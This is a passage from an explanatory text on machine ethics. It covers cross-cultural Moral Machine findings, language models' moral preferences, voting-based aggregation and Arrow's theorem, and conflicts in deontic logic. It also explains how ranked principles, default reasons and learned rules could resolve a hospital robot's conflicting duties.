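The cluster names are a rough guide at best. Spain is in the Western cluster but France is in the Southern one, and Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* notes that Kenya and South Africa are also in the Western cluster. South Africa ranked 38th for sparing the young, just behind the UK at 34th. The clustering also used standardised scores, which show whether a country is above or below average on a preference but not whether the gap is large enough to matter.

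Some of the differences follow social conditions. Players from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. Players from more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more, and the preference for sparing women was weaker where women's health and survival were worse. These are correlations, but some of the preferences may be products of local injustice, which is a reason to be wary of copying local preferences into a machine.

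The sample is very large but not representative. People chose to play, and Awad and colleagues describe them as close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy population that might buy driverless cars. One country in the cluster analysis had 448,125 respondents and another had 101. The dilemmas are also unrealistic, since the car knows for certain who everybody is and who will die. Respondents were not asked in any dilemma whether a car should take status or gender into account at all. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had answered that question in 2017 by proposing to prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age. The proposed ban on distinguishing by age conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the data.

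### The same ranking in 42 countries

The website also had a mode with three classic trolley problems, which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. Two are the lever and footbridge cases. In the third, the player can divert the trolley, as in the lever case, but the side track loops back, and the trolley stops only because it hits the one worker there. The study covers 70,000 people, with at least 200 from each country.

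In the average country, 81 percent of participants accepted the sacrifice in the lever case, 72 percent in the loop case and 51 percent in the footbridge case. Acceptance followed this order in all 42 countries. This is the best evidence so far that people in different cultures share some moral distinctions, although about a third of the participants were young, college-educated men.

However, a shared ranking doesn't give programmers a shared rule, because somebody still has to decide where sacrifice stops being permissible, and countries differ in how readily they accept it. When the average country is split almost evenly over the footbridge dilemma, majority votes in two similar countries could produce opposite rules.

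People accepted sacrifice more often in countries where it is easy to form new relationships and leave old ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who depend on the same few relationships for life may avoid endorsing sacrifice because it could make them look willing to sacrifice a friend. If this is right, the differences partly reflect what it is safe to say about sacrifice. Awad and colleagues also found that comparing the United States with China or Japan exaggerates the gap between East and West, because the United States is among the Western countries most willing to sacrifice, while China and Japan are among the Eastern countries least willing.

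### What language models choose

Instead of writing a code for each country, a developer might rely on a language model to have learned the local norms from its training data. Takemoto (2023) gave the self-driving car dilemmas to four models in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*. The models mostly had the same preferences as people, but often stronger ones. For example, people slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers and women over men, and every model except Llama 2 favoured them much more. PaLM 2 slightly preferred to save the smaller group, but when asked why, it often answered that fewer people would die.

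*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) found both patterns in a wider range of models. Some had preferences about 0.3 stronger than those of humans, on a scale where the human preference for the young is 0.49, and others reversed human priorities.

An exaggerated preference matters when one system makes many decisions. If 55 percent of people would spare a pedestrian over a car's passengers, a thousand human drivers would make a mixture of choices, but a thousand copies of a model that always follows the majority would all sacrifice the passengers. The problem isn't limited to language models, because a voting rule that decides every case by majority has the same effect.

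Larger models come closer to average human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 model versions with 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters. A tenfold increase in size reduced the distance from human preferences by about 21 percent. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer to human preferences, especially small ones.

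The target in that study is the worldwide average of a self-selected sample, and a model can get closer to it without getting closer to any particular country. People in the Eastern cluster favour the young much less than average, so a model that matched the average would favour the young more than most people there want. *Culture in the Code* (2026) argues that alignment with "human" values often means alignment with Western ones, and cites evidence that models misrepresent people outside rich Western societies. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with particular countries using the World Values Survey and Pew's surveys, which suit this purpose better because their organisers try to recruit representative samples.

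A model's answers can also depend on the language of the question. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) report such shifts in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, citing work by Jin and others, and *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) examines similar mismatches between languages. These shifts shouldn't be treated as cultural sensitivity, because a Turkish patient in Berlin may type in German without holding German values.

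Small changes in wording matter too. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) used the website's original texts and found that GPT-3.5's answers favored sparing fewer people, whereas Takemoto had found that they favored sparing more. This is probably because Takemoto asked which case was "better for autonomous driving", but nobody tested this. A written rule at least gives the same verdict in every language, as long as the translators agree on its predicates.

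### Formal ethics outside the Western tradition

Most formal systems start from Western theories. Zoshak and Dew's survey, cited by McKinlay and colleagues, found this for artificial moral agents in general. Most of the systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues classified used deontology, consequentialism or a mixture, which is consistent with that finding.

Some formal work covers other traditions, and the most developed examples come from religious law. *Mīmāṃsā deontic logic* (2017) presents a new logic of obligation and necessity based on the Mīmāṃsā school of Indian philosophy. The logic formalises general principles that the school's scholars developed for interpreting the commands in the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures. The paper also mentions a logic for the Talmud with a separate mechanism for resolving conflicts between obligations. Traditions with centuries of legal argument suit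 formalisation rather well because their scholars have already discussed what follows from what.

Work on Islamic ethics is at an earlier stage. *Real Islamic Logic* (2011) proposed a logic that Muslims could apply outside court to reduce the burden on judges, but had no proof of concept. *Thinging Ethics for Software Engineers* (2018) diagrams how a person applies Islamic rules to an intended act and judges it permitted or prohibited. The diagram was for teaching a computer ethics class, and a machine would also need the rules, which the diagram doesn't specify.

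The proposals for Buddhist and Confucian ethics are mostly sketches. *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests representing compassion as a parameter in a mathematical model of how an agent acts on its predictions. *PRISM* (2025) tries to fit Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist ethics and the main Western theories into one framework, and only hypothesises that other traditions would fit. *I Need Your Advice* (2021) cites an experiment that compared robots giving deontological, virtue-based and Confucian advice to encourage honesty. The experiment tested how people respond to the advice, so the robot didn't need to reason as a Confucian.

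Ubuntu, a family of ideas from southern Africa, shows why a machine may need more than new weights to take in a new tradition. *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an act as right under Ubuntu if it connects people rather than separating them, for instance by reducing discord. In a talk summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz uses Ubuntu to explain why you should save your mother rather than a stranger: you and she have a long-standing communal tie.

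To compute this, a program needs to represent relationships and their history, but most of the systems described so far represent patients, pedestrians and outcomes. The Moral Machine also left relationships out. Its dilemmas never included a pedestrian who was the player's mother, so the experiment couldn't measure how much weight different cultures give to such ties. R2 also has no mother of its own, so a programmer would have to decide whose relationships should count when it acts, a question that doesn't come up when a person follows Ubuntu.

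### Letting a million people vote

A designer can combine people's judgments, whatever they are based on, instead of choosing a tradition. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built such a system from Moral Machine data in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They argue that if ethicists can't agree on the true principles, a machine can use society's opinion as an approximation. A self-driving car would use the system only if it had no technical way to avoid an accident and the law didn't settle the matter.

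First, they collected 18.25 million choices between pairs of outcomes from 1.3 million people. They described each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of people and whether they were crossing legally.

Next, they learned a model of each voter. The model gives every feature a weight, and an outcome's score is the weighted sum of its features. If β is the list of a voter's weights, the probability that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

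Φ(β · (x − z))

Here β · (x − z) is the difference between the two scores, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns a difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, 0.3 gives about 62 percent and 1 gives about 84 percent. The learning program looks for the weights that make the voter's actual choices most likely.

Noothigattu and colleagues then averaged all the voters' weights into one summary model, because a car has a fraction of a second to decide and can't consult 1.3 million models. When a dilemma arises, the summary model scores the available outcomes and a voting rule picks the winner. The researchers proved that, for models of this kind, most common voting rules accept the outcome with the highest average score, so designers don't have to agree on which of those rules to use.

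An invented example shows what the averaging does. Three voters judge whether a car should spare three jaywalkers or one person crossing legally.

| | Weight per person | Weight for crossing legally | Score: three jaywalkers | Score: one legal pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Voter 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Voter 3 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.93 | 1.2 | 1.33 |

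Two of the three voters would spare the jaywalkers, but the summary model spares the legal pedestrian because Voter 3's preference is stronger. The different voting rules therefore agree partly because the averaging has already settled the voters' disagreement. Nobody asked the voters how strongly they felt, so the model infers it from their choices. It gives larger weights to people who choose consistently, so someone who sticks to a simple rule may have more influence than someone who finds the dilemmas hard.

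To check the averaging, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary model's choices with the results of a vote among the individual models. The winners matched in 98.2 percent of dilemmas with two outcomes and 95.1 percent of those with ten. This shows that averaging the individual models loses little, but not that those models accurately represent the voters. Each voter made only about 14 choices on average, which is very little evidence for estimating 23 weights. In simulations with ten features, models learned from 30 choices per voter picked the right winner 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 92.4 percent for 100 choices.

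### When the majority goes round in a circle

Suppose a designer dislikes averaging and wants the machine to follow the majority. Three communities of equal size share a hospital and disagree about who should decide how much R2 tells a dying patient.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community 1 | Patient | Family | Doctor |
| Community 2 | Family | Doctor | Patient |
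| Community 3 | Doctor | Patient | Family |

Communities 1 and 3 prefer the patient to the family, communities 1 and 2 prefer the family to the doctor, and communities 2 and 3 prefer the doctor to the patient. Each community's ranking is sensible, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever option the hospital adopts, two thirds of the people would prefer the same alternative.

If the hospital holds two votes, whoever sets the order can choose the result. When the first vote is between patient and family, the patient wins and then loses to the doctor. When the first vote is between family and doctor, the family wins and then loses to the patient.

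Arrow's theorem limits voting between people as well as voting between ethical theories. It applies to any method that can combine whatever rankings a finite group of voters gives three or more options into one collective ranking without circles. If such a method respects unanimous preferences and no single voter always decides the result, it must violate independence, the condition that the collective order of any two options depends only on how the voters order those two.

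The points-based Borda rule violates independence. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Option x wins by 6 points to y's 5. If u and v become unavailable, y wins by 3 points to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. A car that used this rule could change its decision about two groups of pedestrians because a third escape route had closed.

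Arrow's theorem leaves room for fair collective decisions, though people sometimes take it to prove them impossible. With only two options, majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions. It also works when the options lie on a line and everybody prefers options closer to their own favourite, as they might with the length of visiting hours (an odd number of voters avoids ties). The theorem covers only methods that use rankings alone, so a method that also uses the strength of people's preferences can avoid this limit, if one person's strength of preference can be meaningfully compared with another's.

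The voting system for cars avoids the problem in this last way. Its summary model gives every outcome a score that doesn't depend on the other outcomes, so removing a losing option never changes the winner. But its designers have to assume that a score of 1 means the same for every voter. An ethics committee faces the same difficulty when it compares two moral theories, but here there are 1.3 million scales to match instead of two.

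### Who gets a vote?

A rule that combined everybody's preferences perfectly could still give a bad verdict, because the majority can be wrong. Moral Machine players tended to spare executives over homeless people, so a car that followed an accurate summary of their preferences would act on a popular prejudice. It would endanger homeless people, who would be among the least likely to have played the game.

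Averaging can also leave a minority with almost no influence. Suppose 80 percent of people care only about whether pedestrians are crossing legally, with a weight of 1, and 20 percent care only about the number of lives saved, with a weight of 1 per person. The average weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so when the two considerations conflict, the minority's choice wins only if it saves more than four extra lives. The groups in the game have one to five members, so the difference is never more than four, and the minority decides only the cases where the majority is indifferent. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) takes its title from this kind of worry.

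Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that it is contentious to let gender and profession influence who lives. Designers can delete those features. They can also apply legal or ethical principles wherever these exist and use the vote only where they don't. Both measures are sensible, but each takes a decision away from the voters because someone else has judged that they shouldn't make it.

Someone also has to decide who votes and how much each vote counts. Counting every Moral Machine player equally gives the country with 448,125 respondents more than 4,000 times the influence of the one with 101, while counting every country equally gives each respondent in the second country more than 4,000 times the influence of each respondent in the first. A designer could weight countries by population, but that would still leave out small children and people without internet access, even though cars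 can hit them too. Another vote couldn't settle who should be included, because the designer would first have to decide who could take part in it.

The choice is easier to defend for a narrow task. Noothigattu and colleagues describe how researchers used the same approach with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and employees. Many made up to 100 choices, and the models of these voters predicted about 90 percent of their choices correctly. The voters knew the work and were affected by the results, but the people who ate the food had a say only through the organisations that served them.

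### A different code for each country

The other formal answer is to let the ethical code vary. *ArGen* (2025), a system that regulates language models with policies written as code, treats ethics as something users should be able to configure for different cultures, and *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) proposes robots with adjustable ethics. Formal methods suit this well because a hospital group can keep the same logic and prover everywhere and change only the rules, and an auditor can compare the Japanese and Brazilian versions line by line. With a language model whose answers shift when the language changes, the auditor would have to find the differences by testing.

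Local codes also avoid averages that suit nobody. If one country wants R2 to speak to the family first and another wants it to speak to the patient first, R2 can follow each country's preference, whereas a worldwide vote would impose one country's answer on the other. But a national code still imposes one answer on minorities and individuals within the country who disagree with it.

Whether a machine should copy a local preference depends partly on why the preference exists. Where there are few safe crossings, even people who respect the law as much as anyone can reasonably be lenient to jaywalkers, so a car's code could vary with the roads. But in countries where women have worse chances of survival, the preference for sparing women is weaker, and writing that into a car would add to a disadvantage those women already have.

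A car that crosses a border can follow the code of the country it is in, as human drivers do with speed limits. If France allowed cars to favour children and Germany adopted its commission's proposal, a car from Strasbourg would have to stop considering age halfway across the Rhine, which is odd but easy to program.

Location helps less when the people involved are in different places. Suppose a patient in one country uses a monitoring service based in another. The first country's code requires the service to tell the patient about a fatal diagnosis, and the second country's code forbids telling anyone but the family. If both codes apply, the specification contains O(tell) and O(¬tell), which is a contradiction in standard deontic logic. Following the stricter code works if one country forbids something that the other merely permits, but not if one forbids what the other requires. The designers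 need a further rule about which code has priority, such as the code of the place where the patient is. Courts have long used rules like this for contracts and marriages that involve two countries, so designers could start from those.

The hardest case is a local norm that violates someone's rights. A hospital might serve a region where most people think a husband should decide whether his wife has an operation. R2 could follow the local norm, or its makers could treat certain rights as constraints everywhere and let local codes vary only within them. The second approach is easy to build, because a planner can remove the forbidden options before it applies local preferences.

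Critics can object that the makers are then imposing foreign values, and the makers should take this seriously because so much of the field rests on Western theories. Human rights have broader support than any single theory, but governments interpret them differently, and a company in California isn't the ideal interpreter. The objection is weaker when it comes from the husbands, because the wife belongs to the same culture and may not share the view attributed to it in a survey. A code that follows the local majority favors the husbands in a local dispute, so it isn't neutral either.

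In a hospital, R2 can often ask a patient what she wants instead of guessing from her nationality. When she arrives, it can ask her in private whom it should tell about her diagnosis and who should make decisions if she can't. Some patients will say that they want their families to decide, and if R2 respects this answer, it is following their culture because they asked it to. A car with failed brakes has no time to ask anybody, so its makers and regulators have to settle on a code beforehand.

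## What happens when two principles conflict?

Duties can contradict each other even within a single hospital's code. Suppose a patient tells R2 in confidence that she has stopped taking her heart medicine. The code requires R2 to keep confidences and to tell a doctor when a patient is in danger, so R2's specification now implies both O(tell) and O(¬tell). A nurse would probably hesitate and then do one or the other, but a program built on standard deontic logic can fail badly.

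### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

Axiom D of standard deontic logic rules out conflicting duties, so R2's two duties contradict it, and a theorem prover can derive any statement from a contradiction. R2 acts when it can prove that an action is permissible. It can now prove that every action is permissible, including ending another patient's life support.

The obvious fix is to delete axiom D. Philosophers who believe in real moral dilemmas would like to delete it anyway. But R2 could then derive a duty to do anything at all. Let "stop" mean that R2 ends somebody's life support:

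1. O(tell), because the patient is in danger.
2. O(¬tell), because she spoke in confidence.
3. O(tell ∨ stop), from line 1, because if R2 tells the doctor, then it is true that R2 tells the doctor or ends the life support.
4. O(stop), from lines 2 and 3, because if R2 must do one of the two and must not tell the doctor, only ending the life support is left.

The same argument works for any other action in place of "stop", and for not doing that action. Every action therefore becomes both obligatory and forbidden, which logicians call deontic explosion.

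Nair's *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations* gives everyday examples in which these steps look harmless. If drivers ought to stay below 50 miles per hour, they ought to stay below 100, which is the kind of inference in line 3. Line 4 resembles the case of Smith, whose country requires him to fight in the army or do public service and whose religion requires him not to fight, so he ought to do public service. In an ordinary logic, new information never overturns a conclusion, and a reasoner can use any conclusion as a premise for the next step. Nair proves that any logic with these two features leads to explosion if it allows both kinds of inference.

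Some logicians reject the inference in line 3. It leads to Ross's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Under this inference, a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it, which somebody could apparently fulfil by burning the letter. Other logicians don't allow separate duties to be combined, which blocks line 4. *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation* (Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte, 2010) objects that this makes the logic too weak, because it no longer implies that Smith ought to do public service.

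Combining duties only when they are consistent with each other does not prevent the explosion. O(¬tell) implies O(¬tell ∨ stop), which is consistent with O(tell), so the two can be combined to give O(stop). Meheus and colleagues instead combine duties by default and withdraw any result that turns out to be affected by a conflict in the premises. On their approach, Smith ought to do public service, and R2 has no duty to end anybody's life support.

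Conflicts can also be hard to find in advance. Meheus and colleagues imagine a man who promises to invite John to his party, promises to invite Peter, and promises his girlfriend not to invite both. He can keep any two of these promises but not all three. A hospital that compared its rules only in pairs would miss a conflict like this. R2's code was consistent until a patient in danger asked it to keep a secret, so the hospital would have to check for contradictions both when it approves the code and while R2 is working.

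Standard systems also treat two conflicting duties as equivalent to a single duty to do something impossible. *Impossible and Conflicting Obligations in Justification Logic* (2023) distinguishes them by recording the reason for each duty. R2 would have one duty to tell the doctor, because of the danger, and another not to, because of the confidence. Recording these reasons doesn't settle what R2 should do, but it lets a hospital rank them.

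### Duties that apply after a mistake

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle in which standard deontic logic finds a conflict that isn't there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains it with a broken promise. A late dose has the same structure:

1. O(on time): R2 ought to give the drug on time.
2. O(on time → ¬page): it ought to be the case that if R2 gives the drug on time, it doesn't page the doctor.
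3. ¬on time → O(page): if R2 doesn't give the drug on time, it ought to page the doctor.
4. ¬on time: the drug is late.

A nurse would understand these instructions and page the doctor. But lines 1 and 2 imply O(¬page), while lines 3 and 4 imply O(page). Under axiom D, the specification is therefore inconsistent. Deleting the axiom would bring back deontic explosion, making every action obligatory.

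Rewriting the formulas doesn't help much. If line 3 becomes O(¬on time → page), it follows from line 1 whatever "page" stands for, so R2 would also have a duty to sing if the drug is late. If line 2 becomes on time → O(¬page), it follows from line 4, because in this logic an "if" statement with a false condition is automatically true. Even without axiom D, the original formulas imply that R2 ought to give the drug on time *and* page the doctor to say it's late.

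This matters because real codes contain many duties that apply only after somebody has broken a rule, such as the duty in data protection law to erase data that a company has processed unlawfully. The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones distinguish ideal duties from actual ones, which take into account what the agent can no longer change. R2's ideal duty is to give the drug on time and not page the doctor, but once the drug is late, its actual duty is to page. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which kind of duty should guide action. A programmer could settle this for R2 by having it act on its actual duties and record the ideal ones it has broken, which an auditor would want to know about.

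Carmo and Jones revised their axioms several times between 1997 and 2022, and the latest version still has a problem. In *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, Kjos-Hanssen (2026) derived a limited explosion from it, in which any other passing grade is acceptable if a student doesn't get the highest one. A hospital wouldn't want R2 to reason like this about a late dose, since ten minutes late is much better than three hours late. According to Thomason, decades of work on Chisholm's puzzle have produced no definitive solution because the puzzle combines several different problems.

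### Ranking the principles

Designers can avoid many of these conflicts by ranking the principles in advance. In *Formal Raising*, Rolf Drechsler and Christina Plump do this with a short program and an illustrative list of principles.

| Principle | Priority |
|---|---|
| Protect life | 100 |
| Avoid serious harm | 90 |
| Don't discriminate | Hard rule |
| Respect autonomy | 70 |
| Don't manipulate | 60 |
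| Tell the truth | 50 |
| Protect privacy | 40 |
| Keep commitments | 30 |

For each possible action, the program receives yes-or-no answers on whether the action would violate each principle. If only one of two actions violates a hard rule, the program rejects that action. Otherwise it counts the violations at each priority level, starting with the most serious, much as the unmanned aircraft did, and chooses the action with fewer violations at the first level where the counts differ. The priority numbers only rank the principles, so a principle numbered 100 isn't twice as important as one numbered 50.

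In the main example, an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth would endanger that person's life (100), while lying violates only truthfulness (50), so the program lies. It still reports the lie as a violation. Similarly, R2 tells the doctor about the heart patient because silence endangers the patient's life, while telling violates privacy and perhaps a commitment.

Because the principles are ranked, nobody had to write exceptions such as "lying is allowed when it protects a life". This saves a lot of work, since eight principles can conflict in 28 different pairs and one ranking covers them all. Some exceptions remain, because Drechsler and Plump define the privacy principle as avoiding *unjustified* disclosure. Whoever decides whether a disclosure violates privacy must first decide whether it is justified.

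If two actions violate exactly the same principles, the program labels the choice "underdetermined". Another part of the system can then ask a person, add a principle or choose on non-ethical grounds such as cost. Drechsler and Plump argue that an arbitrary tie-breaker would give a false impression of certainty. They also want to use these cases to improve the rules and the AI's training.

The method works well when the principles are far apart in importance and it is clear whether each action violates them. It does worse when the amount of harm matters. The table applies the method's comparison rule to some harder choices.

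| Action A | Action B | The program chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Expose one person's data | Expose a million people's data | Neither (underdetermined) |
| Expose a million people's data | Put one person's life in danger | A |
| Lie, and put one life in danger | Tell the truth, and put a hundred lives in danger | B |
| Discriminate, and save a life | Treat everyone fairly, and let the person die | B |

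The program treats exposing one person the same as exposing a million because it counts each as one violation of privacy. This is a nuisance, but the program at least prompts for help. The choice between a lie and a hundred lives is more worrying because the program decides without prompting for help. Both actions endanger life, so they tie at level 100, and the lie breaks the tie at level 50. A designer could fix this example by writing a separate principle for each patient's life, since the program counts violations at each level.

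That wouldn't help with the second row, where any predicted danger to one life outweighs any amount of lost privacy, provided the danger is "substantial" enough for the life principle to cover it. Somebody has to choose that threshold. If the threshold is a 1 percent chance of death, R2 would expose a million medical records to avoid a 1.1 percent risk but wouldn't expose one record to avoid a 0.9 percent risk.

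The last row follows from making non-discrimination a hard rule while leaving life as an ordinary priority. Drechsler and Plump illustrate the hard rule only with a discriminatory action that avoids a minor inconvenience, where the result seems right. But suppose a patient will die without a rare blood type that is more common in one ethnic group, and R2 has time to call only a few donors. If calling people from that group first counts as discrimination, R2 has to call donors at random, even if the patient then dies. The hospital could redefine discrimination to exclude this case, but that would mean writing an exception by hand, which the ranking was supposed to make unnecessary. It could also make life a hard rule, but then both actions would violate a hard rule and the program would go back to comparing priorities.

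Drechsler and Plump call their scheme intentionally simple and don't present the ranking as a universal truth. They acknowledge that a single fixed order may be too rigid and that the program will choose badly if it receives wrong predictions. They suggest priorities that change with the context, partial orders (which leave some principles unranked), and numbers for the size and probability of a harm. They also suggest weighted MaxSAT, which looks for the choice that satisfies the rules with the greatest total weight. This would let many small violations outweigh a large one, but the hospital would have to decide how many breaches of privacy are as bad as one serious injury. Experts did badly at a similar task when they tried to choose penalties for a self-driving car's planner.

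### Reasons that other reasons can defeat

A hospital may want confidentiality to take priority in some situations but not in others. John Horty, whose logic of agency Bringsjord and colleagues used for the hospital robots, developed a way to allow for this in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007). He represents a reason as a default rule, which supports a conclusion unless something defeats it.

Suppose R2 has two default rules about a patient who is in pain and refuses a painkiller:

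- **Pain rule:** if a patient is in pain, give the painkiller.
- **Refusal rule:** if a patient refuses the painkiller, don't give it.

The hospital ranks the refusal rule higher. The program looks for a set of rules that R2 can consistently act on. A rule belongs in the set if it meets three conditions:

- The facts trigger it.
- The conclusions of the chosen rules don't contradict it.
- No triggered rule with a higher priority contradicts it.

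The set must contain every rule that meets these conditions and no others. The pain rule fails the last condition because the patient's refusal triggers the refusal rule, which is higher and contradicts it. The only acceptable set therefore contains the refusal rule alone, and R2 doesn't give the painkiller.

So far this gives the same answer as a fixed ranking. But Horty's theory also lets default rules set the priorities. For example, the hospital could add a rule that ranks reporting above confidentiality during an infectious disease outbreak. Other rules can exclude a reason altogether. If a high fever has left the patient severely confused, such a rule can make R2 disregard the refusal. The pain rule then applies unopposed, even though the hospital still generally ranks refusals above pain.

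If the hospital hasn't ranked two conflicting rules, there can be more than one acceptable set. Suppose two patients need R2 at the same moment and it can reach only one. One set supports helping the first patient, and the other supports helping the second. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reasons as Defaults*, a review of Horty's 2012 book, describes two ways to derive duties from such sets. Under the first, R2 has a duty to do anything that at least one set supports, so it has conflicting duties to help each patient. Under the second, a duty needs support from every set, so R2 has a duty to help one patient or the other. The second is more useful to a robot, which can then pick a patient.

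Neither approach leads to an explosion, because each set is consistent and the program never combines conclusions from different sets. The law and Smith's religion don't contradict each other, so both rules belong to the same set, and Smith ought to do public service. Horty's system removes the feature of ordinary logic that caused trouble by letting a new fact overturn an earlier conclusion. Nair also solves the problem, by explaining duties in terms of reasons. The drawback is that to be sure a conclusion is safe, an auditor has to check the rules that support it and also know that no other fact would defeat them.

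### Weighing the facts

In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025), Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues assign numbers to the facts of the case instead of ranking the principles. Their program builds arguments from principles and facts, and records which arguments attack which.

In one example, a care robot's seriously ill patient refuses her medicine. One argument starts from the principle of doing good and the risk to her health, and concludes that the robot should give her the medicine. Another starts from respect for autonomy and her refusal, and concludes that it shouldn't. The risk has a weight of 7 out of 10 and the refusal 9. An argument is as strong as its weakest fact, so the two conclusions also have weights of 7 and 9.

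The program first finds two consistent solutions, each keeping one principle and giving up the other. It can also keep both principles if the user accepts some inconsistency, which in this case carries a penalty of 7. Because 9 is more than 7, the program weakly recommends not giving the medicine. It shows the options to a person, who can overrule it. Baldi and colleagues want the program to make the conflict clearer and leave the resolution to people.

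Leaving the principles unweighted makes the system look more neutral than it is. Comparing a 9 for refusal with a 7 for risk requires assuming that a point of reluctance matters as much as a point of danger. Whoever designs the two scales makes that ethical judgment. The result is also sensitive to the risk estimate. Baldi and colleagues assume a risk of 7 for a patient with a condition of severity 9 and a mental impairment of 8. Earlier in the paper, they report that the software for estimating risk gives 95 percent for the same severity and impairment. If the risk were 9.5 instead of 7, the program would recommend giving the medicine.

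Another problem is that the 9 measures how reluctant the patient is, not how well she understands her situation. Her mental impairment raises the estimated risk but doesn't lower the weight of her refusal, so a very confused patient who refuses loudly gets a stronger claim to autonomy than a lucid one who refuses politely. Horty's kind of exclusion would handle this better because it can remove the confused refusal from the argument.

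Some apparent conflicts between duties are really disagreements about facts. If one sensor reports that a patient has taken her pill and another reports that she hasn't, R2 seems to have a duty to give the pill and a duty not to. Ranking the duties would be the wrong response, because only one of them is real. R2 could often find out which by counting the remaining pills. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) presents software for this kind of problem. It receives incompatible reports from several artificial agents over time, weighs the arguments for each, and gives people a recommendation.

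### Learning the order from cases

People often find it easier to judge a case than to state the principle behind their judgment. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson relied on this in their medical programs MedEthEx and EthEl. According to Baldi and colleagues, these programs derive decision rules from ethicists' intuitions about training cases. The Andersons' later program GenEth applies the same idea to other domains.

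In the pill case from the discussion of autonomy, telling the supervisor and keeping quiet each had three scores, one per duty. A program can subtract the scores for keeping quiet from the scores for telling to find how much better or worse telling is on each duty. The table adds an invented case about a more important drug.

| The patient refuses | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy | Ethicists' verdict |
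|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pill for slight discomfort | 0 | +2 | −4 | Keep quiet |
| Heart medicine | +2 | +2 | −4 | Tell the supervisor |

The program then uses inductive logic programming to search for a general rule that fits all the examples. One such rule is "tell the supervisor if telling is at least 1 point better at avoiding harm". The same rule with a 2 in place of the 1 also fits both cases, but the two rules give different answers for a patient for whom telling is exactly 1 point better. An ethicist must judge a case like that before the program can choose between them.

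Unlike a fixed ranking, this method lets autonomy take priority when little is at stake but not when a lot is, and nobody has to specify the threshold in advance. An overseer can also read the finished rule and object to it. But people still have to score every case. If one ethicist gives the loss of autonomy a 2 and another gives it a 1, they may get different rules even when they agree about what R2 should do.

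*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis by Lisa Dargasz, combines learning from cases with Horty's default rules. Her robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People sometimes stand in its way, and sometimes they fall into the water and will drown unless the robot rescues them. The robot starts with no moral rules at all and learns them from a "moral judge", who could be a group of people with a stake in how it behaves:

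1. The robot notes the morally relevant facts and works out which of the duties it has learned it can't fulfil together.
2. It looks for sets of default rules that it can consistently act on. If there is more than one, it picks one at random.
3. If the chosen set contains a moral goal, such as a rescue, the robot pursues that goal. Otherwise it continues with the delivery, but a filter blocks actions that would break a moral constraint.
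4. If the judge objects, the judge names the duty the robot should have followed and the reason for it. The robot adds this as a new default rule and ranks it above the rules it has just acted on.

Suppose the robot waits behind somebody on the bridge while another person drowns. The judge tells the robot it should have carried out a rescue because there was a person in the water. From then on, the robot prioritizes rescuing people over not pushing people off the bridge.

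The robot may generalize too far from one correction. The new priority also applies when the person on the bridge is a child or can't swim, unless the robot records those facts. Dargasz writes that a robot is arguably reasoning soundly if it pushes somebody off the bridge to save a drowning person. Many people would disagree, since study participants in the average country were almost evenly split over pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others. If the judge gave the opposite verdict in a later case with the same recorded facts, each rule would have to rank above the other, so the judge would have to withdraw one of the verdicts or name a fact that distinguishes the cases.

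Drechsler and Plump warn against arbitrary tie-breakers like the random choice in step 2. Such a choice is tolerable in training, where the judge can correct the robot, but on a real bridge, a robot that has time to ask should report that its rules don't settle the matter.

Dargasz reports promising results in small simulated worlds, where the robot learned its duties from feedback and acted on them. But the moral judge in these experiments was a program with written rules. The results therefore show that the robot can recover priorities somebody has already written down, but not that it can learn from people who are tired or inconsistent, or who disagree with one another, as hospital staff sometimes do.

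### Can any list of rules be complete?

The philosopher John McDowell argued that nobody can codify a good person's moral outlook. He thought that however carefully people write the rules, applying them mechanically will sometimes be clearly wrong. On his view, a good person's ability to recognise what matters in a situation doesn't consist in following a formula. If McDowell is right, better rankings and more default rules will never resolve every conflict correctly.

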